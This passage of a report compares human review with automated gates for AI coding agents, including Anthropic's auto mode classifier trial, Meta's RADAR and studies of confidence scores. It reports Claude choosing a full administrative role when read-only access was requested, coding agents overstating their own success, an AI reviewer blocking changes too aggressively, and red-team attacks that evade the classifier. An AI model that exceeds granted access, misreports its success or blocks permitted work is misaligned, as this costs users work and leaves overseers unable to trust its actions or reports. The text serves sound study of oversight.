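| Classifier allowed | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

Together, testers and classifier would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%. Having a tester check everything the classifier let through would therefore have added almost nothing. The testers' miss rate of 86% is also far worse than the 60% assumed for the careless reviewer in the cost rule's example. (The 97% approval rate comes from ordinary use of Claude Code, not from this trial.)

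Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's block rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain the decline, but not why testers missed about five in six dangerous commands when they were still fresh.

### What the comparison leaves out

Anthropic calls the test commands "clearly dangerous" but doesn't list them or define the term. It designed auto mode to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. If the test commands came from those categories, the trial tested the classifier on the kinds of danger it was built to block. Anthropic also sells the product and chose what to compare.

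The testers were paid to finish an exercise in a borrowed environment and had nothing to lose. A developer whose own database is at stake may read a deletion command more carefully, and will know better which files matter. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful than usual. Anthropic does not report how much programming experience they had. With more than a thousand testers, chance accounts for only about two percentage points either way, so the doubt is whether the result applies to developers at work.

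The larger omission is that Anthropic doesn't report how often auto mode blocked harmless commands in the trial. A classifier that blocked every command would have caught all 1,053. The false alarm rate matters because dangerous commands are rare. If 100 in 100,000 commands are dangerous and the classifier wrongly blocks 1% of the rest, it stops 89 dangerous commands and 999 harmless ones. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, about 10% of sessions include a block, but this figure doesn't separate justified blocks from mistaken ones. A mistaken block usually does little harm, because Claude looks for another way or asks the user. Claude Code goes back to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session.

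Evidence from real work supports the trial's result, though it is weaker. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions. But users chose their own mode and may have used the two for different work. The sample also contains only flagged sessions, so the percentages don't measure how often such harm occurs in ordinary use.

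Tests with deliberate attacks show more of what the classifier misses. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic warns against reading this as the miss rate on real work, because Apollo built the attacks to find failures. The published figures fall short of the claim by Anthropic's Cat Wu, who had told Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about AI tools, that "we've pretty much mitigated every attack". Anthropic still advises users to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

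The trial may still overstate how well manual review works, because its baseline is a person who sees every command, and many users have turned off some or all permission prompts. Nearly half of those who use Claude Code from the command line have written rules that let some commands run without a prompt, and most of these rules are broad enough to allow almost anything. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts disabled. Without an automated check, these users' commands would often run with no check at all.

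### How Meta's RADAR approves code

Approving a command takes a few seconds, but reviewing code can take hours. Meta has automated some code review too. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes RADAR (Risk Aware Diff Auto Review), which the company introduced because AI tools were producing code faster than people could read it. In one year, the number of changes per developer rose by 51%, the amount of code in each change roughly doubled, and the share of changes reviewed within a day fell.

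A proposed change goes through these steps:

1. **Eligibility.** RADAR first looks at who or what wrote the change. Mechanical rewrites that involve no language model can pass as a group once people have approved the program that makes them. Meta's AI coding agent works from prepared sets of instructions, and its changes qualify only if that set has a clean 60-day record, with no production incidents (failures in live services) and few reverts or human rejections. Human authors need a suitable role and must belong to an on-call rota. RADAR excludes open-source code, code that falls under financial-reporting rules and code that needs additional reviews.
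2. **Risk score.** A machine-learning model predicts how likely the change is to cause harm, mainly a production incident, and ranks it against other changes. By default, a human-written change must be among the safest 5%. The usual limit for AI agents is the safest 20%, or 50% for instructions with a strong record.
3. **AI review.** A language model reads the code and looks for safe patterns, such as removing unused code or adding tests, and for risk signals, such as logic errors and security flaws. The change passes only if everything in it is safe and the reviewer's confidence is at least 8 out of 10.
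4. **Merging.** An AI-written change enters the main code after a delay, during which a person can still reject it. A human author can merge at once and have a colleague review the change afterwards. Stricter checks can waive that later review as well.

Changes that fail a step go to human reviewers. Meta's divisions can adjust the thresholds, and one has relaxed the risk limit for AI-written changes so much that it relies almost entirely on the AI reviewer.

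The risk score was advisory before it became a gate, a change Adams and colleagues describe as a shift from using risk models "for information" to using them "for action". Because RADAR uses only the score's ranking, the score needs good discrimination but not good calibration. They say the model can, for example, flag 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. At those rates, a flagged change is about 13 times as likely to cause an incident as an unflagged one, but 40% of the harmful changes would still go unflagged.

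RADAR has reviewed 535,290 changes and merged 331,720. The changes it reviewed were reverted at one third the rate of other changes and caused production incidents at one fiftieth the rate. But RADAR selects changes because they look safe, so they should cause fewer problems whoever reviews them. The ratios therefore don't show that RADAR reviews better than people do. The rates also count changes that RADAR reviewed but did not merge. If those changes never took effect, all the reverts and incidents came from merged changes, and the ratios for merged changes would be about one half and one thirty-first.

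The choice between RADAR and human review depends on whether people would have stopped the changes that went wrong. Meta had experts examine the incidents, and Adams and colleagues note that none were "deemed to have been detected by a human reviewer", which apparently means that ordinary review would have missed them too. This is more useful than the ratios, although it is a judgement in hindsight. The evidence on thresholds is weaker. Meta raised the share of changes that could pass the risk limit from the safest 25% to the safest 50%, and Adams and colleagues conclude that safety did not suffer. But they report one revert ratio and one incident ratio for the whole rollout, not separate figures from before and after the increase.

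### GreenLight and Copilot's approvals

PyTorch, a widely used open-source machine learning library, has its own version of RADAR. Under the plan that PyTorch (2026) published in May, a change is eligible for automatic approval only if its author is a maintainer who already has the right to approve changes to the files it touches. The system then assesses the change's risk and approves it if it meets the criteria. All other changes need a human reviewer. InfoQ's *Meta Brings Code Review Auto-Approval More Mainstream with PyTorch GreenLight* (2026) reports that the tool was in use by November under the name GreenLight.

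Much of GreenLight's protection comes from limiting eligibility to authors who could have approved the same change if a colleague had written it. GreenLight therefore gives up a second opinion but never lets an outsider's code through. The plan cites Meta's experience with RADAR as evidence and describes RADAR's approvals as "good". Since RADAR excludes open-source code, its revert and incident rates are weak evidence about PyTorch. AI reviewers can also be too strict. In October a maintainer wrote in PyTorch's developer log that Claude had been "overly aggressive" as a code reviewer, and drew up guidance on which problems should block a change.

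In September 2026, GitHub introduced an option to count Copilot's approval towards a merge, which is less specific about what may pass. Administrators can control it for a whole enterprise, an organisation or a single project. If a programmer adds new code after Copilot has approved, the approval lapses.

A project that requires one approval can therefore merge code that no second person has read. In *AI 可以核准 PR 了，先別急著把它算進 Required Approval*, a post on a Taiwanese programming forum, ryanvale (2026) writes that a team of two may have taken that one approval to mean "the other person has looked". With the setting on, the rule still requires one approval, but that approval no longer guarantees this. ryanvale suggests leaving Copilot advisory at first and comparing its assessments with human conclusions for each kind of change. An overall accuracy figure would be misleading, because ten correct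 verdicts on documentation don't make up for one wrong verdict on access permissions. Developers also remain responsible for the code they commit, even if AI wrote it, according to GitHub.

Copilot also misses many problems. GitHub has rebuilt it so that several AI reviewers examine the same change independently and combine their comments. According to *깃허브 코파일럿, AI 리뷰어 여럿이 코드 검토…모델 섞자 치명적 버그 66.2% 잡았다* (송, 2026), mixing models within a $3 budget raised the share of critical bugs caught from 61.3% to 66.2%, which still left about a third undetected. The improvement supports the worry that copies of one model miss the same problems.

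### Risk and separate checkers, not the author's confidence

None of these gates prompts the model that wrote the code or command to state its confidence. Of the coding tools considered here, only GitHub's issue automations do.

At Vercel, a web hosting company, a second model rates the risk of each change and must quote the relevant lines of code before rating it. According to Vercel's *58 percent of PRs in our largest monorepo merge without human review*, the company tuned this model to send too many changes to people rather than too few. It rates 92% of security changes as high-risk, compared with 0.4% of documentation changes. Greptile's *Auto-approve PRs* describes a commercial AI reviewer that approves a change only if its own review scores 5 out of 5 and the risk is below the customer's limit.

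| Gate | Who or what judges | What must hold for work to pass without a person |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub issue automations | The agent that proposes the change | Its own confidence reaches the threshold |
| Claude Code auto mode | A second model | The action is not dangerous |
| RADAR | A risk model and an AI reviewer | The source is eligible, the risk is low and the reviewer is confident |
| GreenLight | An AI reviewer | The author is trusted and the change meets the risk criteria |
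| Vercel | A second model | The change is low-risk |
| Greptile | An AI reviewer | The review is perfect and the risk is below the limit |

A separate checker partly answers the objection to self-grading because it may not share the author's misunderstanding. In one case at Anthropic, a user asked Claude for read-only access to billing data, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. The classifier stopped it because the role did not match the request. RADAR's 60-day records are even further removed from self-assessment because they track what happened to earlier changes.

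RADAR's 8 out of 10 and Greptile's 5 out of 5 are the reviewing model's confidence scores, and a reviewing model can be overconfident too. Adams and colleagues don't report how often reviews scored at 8 or above were right. RADAR limits the harm from overconfidence by also requiring a low risk score, except in the division that has in effect dropped that requirement. The success of these systems is therefore weak evidence for gating on confidence, and almost no evidence for gating on the author's confidence.

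### Replacing the reviewer or changing the review

One reading of the trial is that people should stop approving commands because they are bad at it. Even fresh testers missed most of the dangerous commands, so shorter sessions would not be enough. People caught only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The prompts also take developers' attention away from other work. If Meta's experts are right about the incidents, the same may hold for routine code changes, where human approval adds delay but little protection.

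The other reading is that people were reviewing the wrong thing. A permission prompt shows one command from a long task, and whether the command is harmful may depend on facts the prompt doesn't show. Anthropic found that users reject only 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval. A plan covers many commands at once and describes what the developer is trying to achieve, which the developer knows better than any classifier. But users may reject a plan because they prefer another design, and Anthropic did not insert a dangerous step into plans as it did with commands, so the 39% does not measure how many dangerous plans people catch.

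Code review offers a similar choice. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns that agent-written code often looks clean and passes its tests, and cites research that found more redundancy in it than in human-written code. Redundant code makes a program harder to maintain but may never cause an incident or a revert, so RADAR's safety figures would not capture it. A reviewer who knows the program could look for redundancy and leave formatting and unused code to software. Intercom's *AI is approving our pull requests* reports that agents take part in more than 93% of the software company's pull requests, but only about 19% are approved without a human reviewer.

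The first reading is stronger for routine commands, where a separate checker did far better than people and mistaken blocks usually do little harm. For plans and consequential code changes, nobody has run the equivalent of Anthropic's trial. A company could run one by inserting a known fault into some plans and changes, then comparing reviewers who see everything with reviewers who see only what a checker flagged and why. Until then, the poor results on command prompts justify no longer asking people to approve routine commands, but they don't show that people would do equally badly with fewer and better questions.

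## Experiments in which the stated confidence was wrong

Anthropic's testers saw no confidence score, so the trial doesn't show whether a score would have made them more or less careful. That depends partly on how accurate the score is. Measurements of coding agents in 2026 found large errors in their confidence scores, and several experiments have deliberately given people wrong scores to measure how much harm the errors do and whether people learn to correct them.

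### Agents that predict their own success

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested three models on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of substantial changes to real software. Each model wrote patches, and a second agent running on the same model read each patch and estimated the probability that it was correct. The benchmark's tests showed whether it was.

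| Model | Average predicted success | Actual success | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% | 0.55 |

Newer models have replaced all three, and the tasks were hard, so the gap may be smaller in everyday work today. These three models, though, erred mostly toward overconfidence. Across all the ways Kaddour and colleagues asked for an estimate, the models gave a 70% or higher chance of success in 62% of their estimates for failed tasks, but a chance below 30% in only 11% of their estimates for successful ones.

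The poor discrimination is harder to fix than the overconfidence. With only 100 tasks, the margins of error for GPT's and Claude's AUROCs include 0.5, which is chance. Kaddour and colleagues point out that a well-calibrated agent could accept its most confident patches and send the rest to people, but that would also require good discrimination. A standard rescaling cut GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01. With so little discrimination, however, the corrected scores would be near 35% for most patches, and about as useless to a reviewer or a gate as the shop's flat scorer.

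The estimates also depended on when the agent made them. Claude's average estimate was 17% three quarters of the way through a task and 61% once the patch was finished. Its confidence fell during the work in 97% of runs, slightly more in those that later succeeded. Estimates made before any code existed ranked the tasks at least as well as estimates made with the patch in view. For Claude, the AUROC was 0.64 before and 0.55 after, a difference within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suspect that a plausible patch reassures the agent that reads it. Their explanation is still worth taking seriously, because human reviewers also read patches that look plausible.

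When Kaddour and colleagues told the second agent to look for bugs before giving an estimate, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one task, a patch added a missing field to a library's search function. The ordinary reviewing agent estimated an 85% chance that the patch would work. The bug-hunting agent noticed that a later step would drop the field again and estimated 25%, and the patch did fail. For GPT, however, the new prompt lowered the estimates for good and bad patches about equally, so rescaling the original estimates would have worked better. Claude's estimates fell by 16 points on bad patches and 8 on good ones. That difference would help a gate, but with 100 tasks it could be due to chance. The search for bugs also raised the cost of each estimate from $0.23 to $0.52.

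Training may do more than prompting. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a small open model to state, at every step of a task, the probability that it would eventually succeed. The reward for a stated confidence $c$ is

$$r = 1-(c-Y)^2$$

where $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeds and 0 if it fails. If the true chance of success is $p$, the average reward is $1-p(1-p)-(c-p)^2$, which is highest when $c=p$. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time therefore earns 0.43 on average by stating 90%, and 0.79 by stating 30%.

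On simulated household tasks, this training cut the calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12. On recordings of tasks in three simulated environments, it raised the AUROC from between 0.46 and 0.58 to between 0.68 and 0.85. The number of steps taken and the length of the output explain part of that gain, since they predicted success about as well in two of the three environments. After Hathidara removed their influence, the AUROC was still between 0.63 and 0.81. The trained agent mainly learned to recognise tasks it would fail, and was worse at telling a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. That would help an organisation decide which tasks to give an agent, but it is less useful to a reviewer with a finished patch, who needs to know whether that attempt went wrong. The model has only 7 billion parameters, so the experiment supports the method but is weak evidence about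 commercial agents.

### Confidence that people read into an explanation

People form a view of how sure a system is even when the screen shows no number. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues showed 301 people questions with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked them to estimate the probability that each answer was right. Participants never saw the model's internal confidence, which the researchers calculated from token probabilities. The models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are now old. Most participants didn't know enough to answer the harder questions themselves, so they had to judge largely by the explanation.

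People who read the models' ordinary explanations overestimated how often the answers were right. In a second experiment, the researchers varied the length of the explanations and whether they opened with low, medium or high confidence. Longer explanations made people more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. When the researchers matched the opening words to the model's internal confidence, people estimated the answers' accuracy better and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

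Hiding the score therefore does not make a review neutral, because analysts may take the length of a long explanation from Claude Security as a sign that the flaw is real. The experiment also supports showing confidence in some form, because the models' token probabilities contained information about which answers were wrong, and the ordinary explanations did not convey it.

### What people can do with an accurate score

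Even an accurate confidence score may not improve decisions. Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration*, had 72 online workers predict from census data whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants made their own prediction, received help from a model and then chose which prediction to use. Some also saw how many times out of ten the model was right on similar people. The researchers had checked that these figures were well calibrated.

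Participants who saw the model's confidence scores adopted its prediction more often when its confidence was above 80%, and seemed to trust it less when its confidence was below 60%. Those who saw no scores relied on the model about equally at every confidence level. But the scores did not significantly improve the accuracy of the final predictions.

Zhang and colleagues suggest that people and model found the same cases hard. A little arithmetic shows why that matters. Sort the cases into bands by confidence, and let $s_b$ be the share of cases in band $b$, $a_b$ the model's accuracy there and $h_b$ the person's. Someone who follows whichever is more accurate in each band achieves

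$$A^{*}=\sum_b s_b\,\max(a_b,h_b)$$

while someone who always follows the model achieves $\sum_b s_b a_b$. The two differ only if the person is more accurate than the model in at least one band. In this experiment the model was right 75% of the time and people 65%, and the model did better in every band, including the lowest. The best use of the score by itself was therefore to ignore it and follow the model. (People could still do better if they knew which of their own answers were reliable, which the formula leaves out.)

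An automated gate would have had the same problem, because these participants would have made more errors than the model on the low-confidence cases deferred to them. Both uses of confidence need a person who knows something the model doesn't. Zhang and colleagues tried to give participants this advantage by showing them marital status and hiding it from the model, but the change lowered the model's accuracy by only one percentage point and made no significant difference to the result. Each version of the experiment had nine participants, so a small benefit could also have gone undetected.

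### High and low labels that point the wrong way

In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues reported what happens when the confidence label on advice contradicts its quality. They gave 184 people 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer labeled high, medium or low confidence and could change their own. The researchers scripted the advice to be right on ten puzzles and wrong on ten. This 50% accuracy was still better than that of people working alone, who averaged about 26% in a pilot study.

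On eight puzzles, which Fregosi and colleagues call calibrated, the confidence label was high when the advice was right and low when it was wrong. On seven miscalibrated puzzles the labels were reversed, and on the other five the label was medium. Between the first answer and the last, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the calibrated puzzles and by 2 on the miscalibrated ones.

Two measures describe how people went wrong. Automation bias concerns people who were right at first and then saw wrong advice:

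$$\text{AB}=\frac{\text{odds}(\text{right at first, wrong advice, wrong at the end})}{\text{odds}(\text{right at first, wrong advice, right at the end})}$$

Conservatism bias concerns people who were wrong at first and then saw right advice:

$$\text{CB}=\frac{\text{odds}(\text{wrong at first, right advice, wrong at the end})}{\text{odds}(\text{wrong at first, right advice, right at the end})}$$

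In both, a value of 1 means that the harmful outcome is as common as the good one, and lower is better.

| Cases | Automation bias | Conservatism bias |
|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| Medium confidence | 0.07 | 1.44 |
| Low confidence | 0.14 | 5.96 |
| Calibrated | 0.14 | 0.54 |
| Miscalibrated | 0.46 | 6.29 |

The last two rows contain almost no new information. Automation bias can occur only when the advice is wrong, and wrong advice counts as calibrated if its label is low and as miscalibrated if its label is high. The calibrated value is therefore the same as the low-confidence value, and the miscalibrated value is the same as the high-confidence value. This is also almost exactly true of conservatism bias, with the labels swapped. The figures would look the same if people simply followed "high" and discounted "low", so they can be explained without Fregosi and colleagues'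 suggestion that participants may have sensed when a label didn't fit.

Surprisingly, most of the harm came from right advice labelled "low", because people who had the wrong answer usually kept it when they saw that label. People who had the right answer usually kept it too, even against wrong advice labelled "high". Most first answers were wrong, so people had more to gain from good advice than to lose from bad advice. A reviewer who is usually right would have more to lose from an overconfident system, such as the coding agents that Kaddour and colleagues tested.

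The 20-point gain is a best case, because the "calibrated" labels in this experiment separated right advice from wrong perfectly (an AUROC of 1). The miscalibrated labels were perfectly reversed. A real system's high and low labels are a mixture of the two. If 70% of the labels fit and the two gains average in that proportion, accuracy would rise by about 15 points. Some of that rise would come from the advice itself, but how much is unknown, because nobody saw the advice without a label. The calibrated and miscalibrated cases also used different puzzles, which may not have been equally hard.

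### A ten-point error that few people notice

A more common fault is a score that is somewhat too high on average. In *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) asked 126 people to say whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. Participants had advice from a simulated AI that was right 70% of the time. Its stated confidence averaged 60% for one group, 70% for another and 80% for the third. Participants practised on ten photographs without feedback, judged whether the AI's confidence was too low, about right or too high, and then classified 30 more photographs.

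Most people in the two miscalibrated groups did not notice the error. The researchers then repeated the experiment with another 126 people. During practice, they told each group whether its AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave feedback on every photograph.

| AI's average confidence | Noticed the error, without help | Noticed the error, with help | Gain in accuracy, without help | Gain in accuracy, with help |
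|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 29% | 76% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% | (no error) | (no error) | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% | 26% | 74% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

Without help, people with the overconfident AI accepted more of its wrong advice than those with the calibrated one, 41% against 28% by the researchers' measure. Help reduced the 41% to 32%, but people also rejected more of the good advice. They had lost trust in the AI's answers as well as its confidence scores, although the answers were as accurate as before. The two effects roughly cancelled, so help barely changed how much people's accuracy improved from their first answers to their final ones.

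Without advice, people identified the city in about 65% of the photographs. If each group started near that level, advice with accurate confidence scores raised their accuracy to about 77%, and advice with overconfident scores raised it to about 72%. The AI alone was right 70% of the time, so overstating its confidence by ten points removed most of people's improvement over the AI. A uniform error like this would not have affected an automated gate whose threshold was set from past outcomes.

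This experiment is evidence against relying on a warning label to correct for an overconfident system. AWS's advice to explain what the scores mean is still sensible, but the explanation has to tell people what to do with a particular number. A reviewer told only that "this system is overconfident" has to guess whether 80% means 70% or 40%, and displaying 70% instead would have removed the need to guess.

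### Whether reviewers can learn to correct a score

The participants in that experiment received feedback on at most ten photographs. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) gave 200 people fifty rounds with feedback, and they learned much more. In each round, participants watched moving coloured dots for one second, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and its confidence in that answer. They judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgment was correct. Each colour had the same number of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue.

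The AI was right half the time in all four versions, and only its confidence differed. In the overconfident version, its confidence was typically around 88% when it was right and 50% when it was wrong. In the reversed version, the AI was probably wrong when its confidence was high.

| Version | Correct judgements, rounds 1–10 | Correct judgements, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
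| Overconfident | 55% | 87% |
| Underconfident | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed | 42% | 69% |

People at first accepted 62% of the overconfident AI's wrong answers, but only 19% by the end. The reversed score was much harder to learn, and 44% of the people who saw it failed, compared with fewer than 15% in the other versions. Li and Steyvers define failure as being right no more than 60% of the time in the last twenty rounds. Those who failed with the reversed score had mostly stopped using it, while those who succeeded had learned to treat high confidence as low and low confidence as high.

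Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a model in log-odds. If $c$ is the AI's stated confidence and $v$ is how likely the person thinks it is to be right, then

$$\log\frac{v}{1-v}=b+w\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

Here $b$ is the person's general trust in the AI and $w$ is how strongly the person responds to differences in the score. After each round, the person compares $v$ with the outcome $g$ (1 if the AI was right, 0 if not) and adjusts both:

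$$b\leftarrow b+\alpha_b\,(g-v),\qquad w\leftarrow w+\alpha_w\,(g-v)\,\log\frac{c}{1-c}$$

The learning rates $\alpha_b$ and $\alpha_w$ determine the size of the adjustments. At the start, the typical participant with the overconfident AI hardly distinguished between a stated 60% and a stated 80%, treating them as about 70% and about 80%. After fifty rounds, $b$ had fallen from 0.62 to −1.9 and $w$ had risen to about 2.8, so the same person treated 60% as roughly one chance in three and 80% as nearly nine in ten. People had learned to trust the AI less overall and to pay more attention to its score.

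This result is good news for advisory use, but the experiment made learning easy. The scores separated right answers from wrong ones so well that an ideal observer would have judged 97% of the rounds correctly, which implies an AUROC close to 1. The coding agents' AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58 when they reviewed finished patches. Practice can teach people what a score means, but it doesn't make the score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The AI was also wrong in half the rounds, so participants saw about 25 errors in nine minutes. A reviewer whose system is wrong 5% of the time would need about 500 cases to see as many.

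Neither Li and Steyvers nor the other researchers measured how often reviewers at work find out whether they were right. It probably varies a lot. A programmer who runs the tests on a patch may know within minutes. Someone who lets an agent close a bug report may never hear that it was a mistake, and a worker at a child-welfare hotline may wait months for an outcome that other people's decisions have also changed. Feedback is often one-sided too. The shop may later discover that its employee paid a fraudulent refund, but a customer whose honest claim was rejected may just shop elsewhere. A reviewer who rejects everything with a low score may therefore never learn that the scores should have been higher.

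An organisation can supply the missing feedback by having someone check a sample of both approved and rejected cases and showing reviewers the results. It can also use those results to correct the scores for everyone in software, which seems better than having each reviewer learn the same correction separately and relearn it after every change of model. Human learning is more valuable where rescaling can't help, such as in recognising the kinds of case in which a system is confidently wrong.

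There is some evidence of such learning among experts. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, organised trivia tournaments in which 23 experienced players teamed up with AI agents. On one type of question, a team agreed on an answer and then saw two agents' answers, each with a confidence score and an explanation. In one case the team had to name the element midway between boron and fluorine. One agent answered carbon with 93% confidence, and the other nitrogen with 87%. The team correctly chose nitrogen, despite its lower score.

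Players had good reason to be wary of the confidence scores. Different people had built the agents from different models, so one agent's 93% was not comparable with another's 87%. Teams gave the scores as their reason for just 2.2% of decisions, and only 52.3% of those decisions were right. They relied mostly on agreement between the agents and on their own knowledge. Over the rounds, their accuracy when the agents disagreed rose from 27% to 75%. Explanations helped if they pointed to specific clues in the question, which players could check. The teams' final answers were right 81.7% of the time, compared with 42.8% for their first answers and 59.4% for an agent picked at random.

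The tournament also let agents act without approval. On the other type of question, an agent could answer as soon as it was confident enough, and a wrong answer lost the team points and its chance at the question. This was in effect an automated gate, which the team could switch off by muting the agent. The team still saw a muted agent's advice on later questions. Gor and colleagues estimate that eight of the nine teams scored more points than they would have without muting. The agents got 29% of the answers they gave this way wrong, compared with 20% for the players. Teams that watched an agent's results could therefore tell that it was worth consulting but not worth letting act alone. However, 73% of the decisions to mute came later than would have been best.

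### Exaggerating confidence on purpose

All of this assumes that an accurate score is the right one to show. But people do not take probabilities at face value. Prospect theory, a theory of decision-making by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, holds that people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. It describes the perceived probability as

$$w(p)=\frac{p^{\gamma}}{\bigl(p^{\gamma}+(1-p)^{\gamma}\bigr)^{1/\gamma}}$$

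With $\gamma=0.71$, a value estimated for Americans, a stated 90% feels like 79%.

In *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025) showed people forecasts of rain or of whether a borrower would repay a loan, and asked how likely they were to cancel an outing or approve the loan. Ordinary recalibration cut the error of the rain forecasts from 0.089 to 0.008, but people's decisions followed the forecasts no more closely than before. The original error was small, so there was little for people to notice. Decisions did follow the forecasts more closely when the researchers recalibrated the forecasts and then displayed a more extreme number, chosen so that it would feel like the true one. People's stated trust stayed the same.

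Nizri and colleagues measured only how closely people followed a forecast, which does not show whether they decided well. Their method adjusts the score for display, so an organisation that also used the adjusted score to set a gate's threshold would overestimate how often the accepted cases are right. To avoid this, it would have to keep two scores and make sure that nobody confuses them.

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou exaggerated the confidence shown with advice to make people's final answers more accurate (*Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, 2022). They first recorded how people responded to advice on four tasks, such as dating paintings and detecting sarcasm. People changed their answer or their certainty only about half the time. The researchers then trained a model to predict these responses and used it to choose how to inflate the confidence scores. Their formula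 has a setting that raises the lowest confidence people see. When it is set to 1, advice no better than a guess appears with 73% confidence.

New participants who saw inflated scores did better on nearly all the tasks than those who saw the original scores. Among British participants, accuracy was 8.5 percentage points higher for paintings and 1.7 points higher for photographs of cities. This seems to contradict Li, Yang and colleagues, who also used photographs of cities and found that overconfidence did harm.

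The quality of the advice probably explains much of the difference. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, the advice was right on 90% of the paintings and 87% of the cities, while people alone were right on about 64% and 71%. When advice is that much better than the person, almost anything that makes people follow it will help. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the AI was right 70% of the time and people 65%, so following it more often introduced many more errors. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' simulation, the benefit of inflating confidence also fell with the advice's accuracy, from 3.1 points when the advice was 85% accurate to 0.7 points when it was 75% accurate. The coding agents were right on only 22% to 35% of their tasks, and their confidence was already inflated.

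Vodrahalli and colleagues acknowledge that their method can mislead users and is not suitable for practical use. The "AI" in their experiment was the average answer of earlier participants, none of the tasks required experts, and participants got no feedback on individual answers. The benefit of exaggerated confidence might not last, because Li and Steyvers' participants learned to discount an overconfident AI within fifty rounds once they had feedback. Users who discovered the exaggeration might also stop trusting good answers, as happened when Li, Yang and colleagues told people that the AI was overconfident.

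When advice is this accurate, a person may not need to make the decision at all. In the first round of data collection, people dated 75.5% of paintings correctly when they saw the advice. In the later experiment, the advice alone was correct for 90%. Inflated confidence scores raised people's accuracy part of the way to that level because people deferred to the advice more often. A rule that accepted the advice automatically would have reached it without misleading anyone.

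## A fact-checking experiment that compared showing with automating

In most of these experiments, researchers compared ways of showing a score and only calculated afterwards how an automated gate would have performed. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, compared showing and automating directly. They asked members of the public to judge whether statements were true. Under some policies, people saw an AI's estimate and decided every case. Under others, software decided the statements on which the AI was confident and left the rest to people.

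The statements came from FEVEROUS, a database of claims based on Wikipedia that annotators labelled true or false. After dropping unsuitable entries, the researchers had 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. GPT-4o, a leading model at the time, assessed each one without internet access. The researchers computed a raw score from its token probabilities for "true" and "false", then recalibrated the score against the labels, using 200 bins.

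The recalibrated score, $x$, is the probability that a statement is true, so a score of 0.1 means the AI is 90% confident that the statement is false. The AI's confidence in its answer is $\max(x, 1-x)$, and because the scores are calibrated, this is also how often someone who always followed the AI would be right.

### How accurate people are when they see the score

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements with the score on the screen. They could search the web, and they learned the correct answer after each statement. They earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and accurate probability estimates improved their chances in a $20 lottery.

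From these judgements Agarwal and colleagues estimated $V(x)$, the probability that a person classifies a statement correctly after seeing a calibrated score of $x$. The best achievable accuracy at each score is then

$$W(x)=\max\{V(x),\;x,\;1-x\}$$

If $V(x)$ is lower than $\max(x, 1-x)$, people who see the score do worse than the score alone, so the decision should be automated. Otherwise, a person should make it.

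At a score of 0.5, automation would be right half the time. People who saw that score were right 62% of the time, so people should review these statements. At 0.81, an automatic "true" is right 81% of the time, but people's estimated accuracy was 79%. If people corrected 10 of the AI's 19 errors in every 100 such statements, for example, they must also have changed 12 of its 81 correct answers to wrong ones. Automation is better here even if review costs nothing, because $V(x)$ includes both the errors people correct and the ones they introduce.

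Someone who weighed all the evidence correctly would never do worse than the AI's score, since they could always copy it. These participants did worse whenever the score was below 0.33 or above 0.69. They gained about as much on the uncertain statements in between, so their overall accuracy was 73.5%, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%.

The resulting rule automatically labels statements "false" below 0.33 and "true" above 0.69, and leaves everything in between to people. Both cutoffs correspond to a little over two-thirds confidence, far lower than the shop's 85%. Under this rule, the AI only has to be more reliable than a member of the public who spends less than a minute on each statement.

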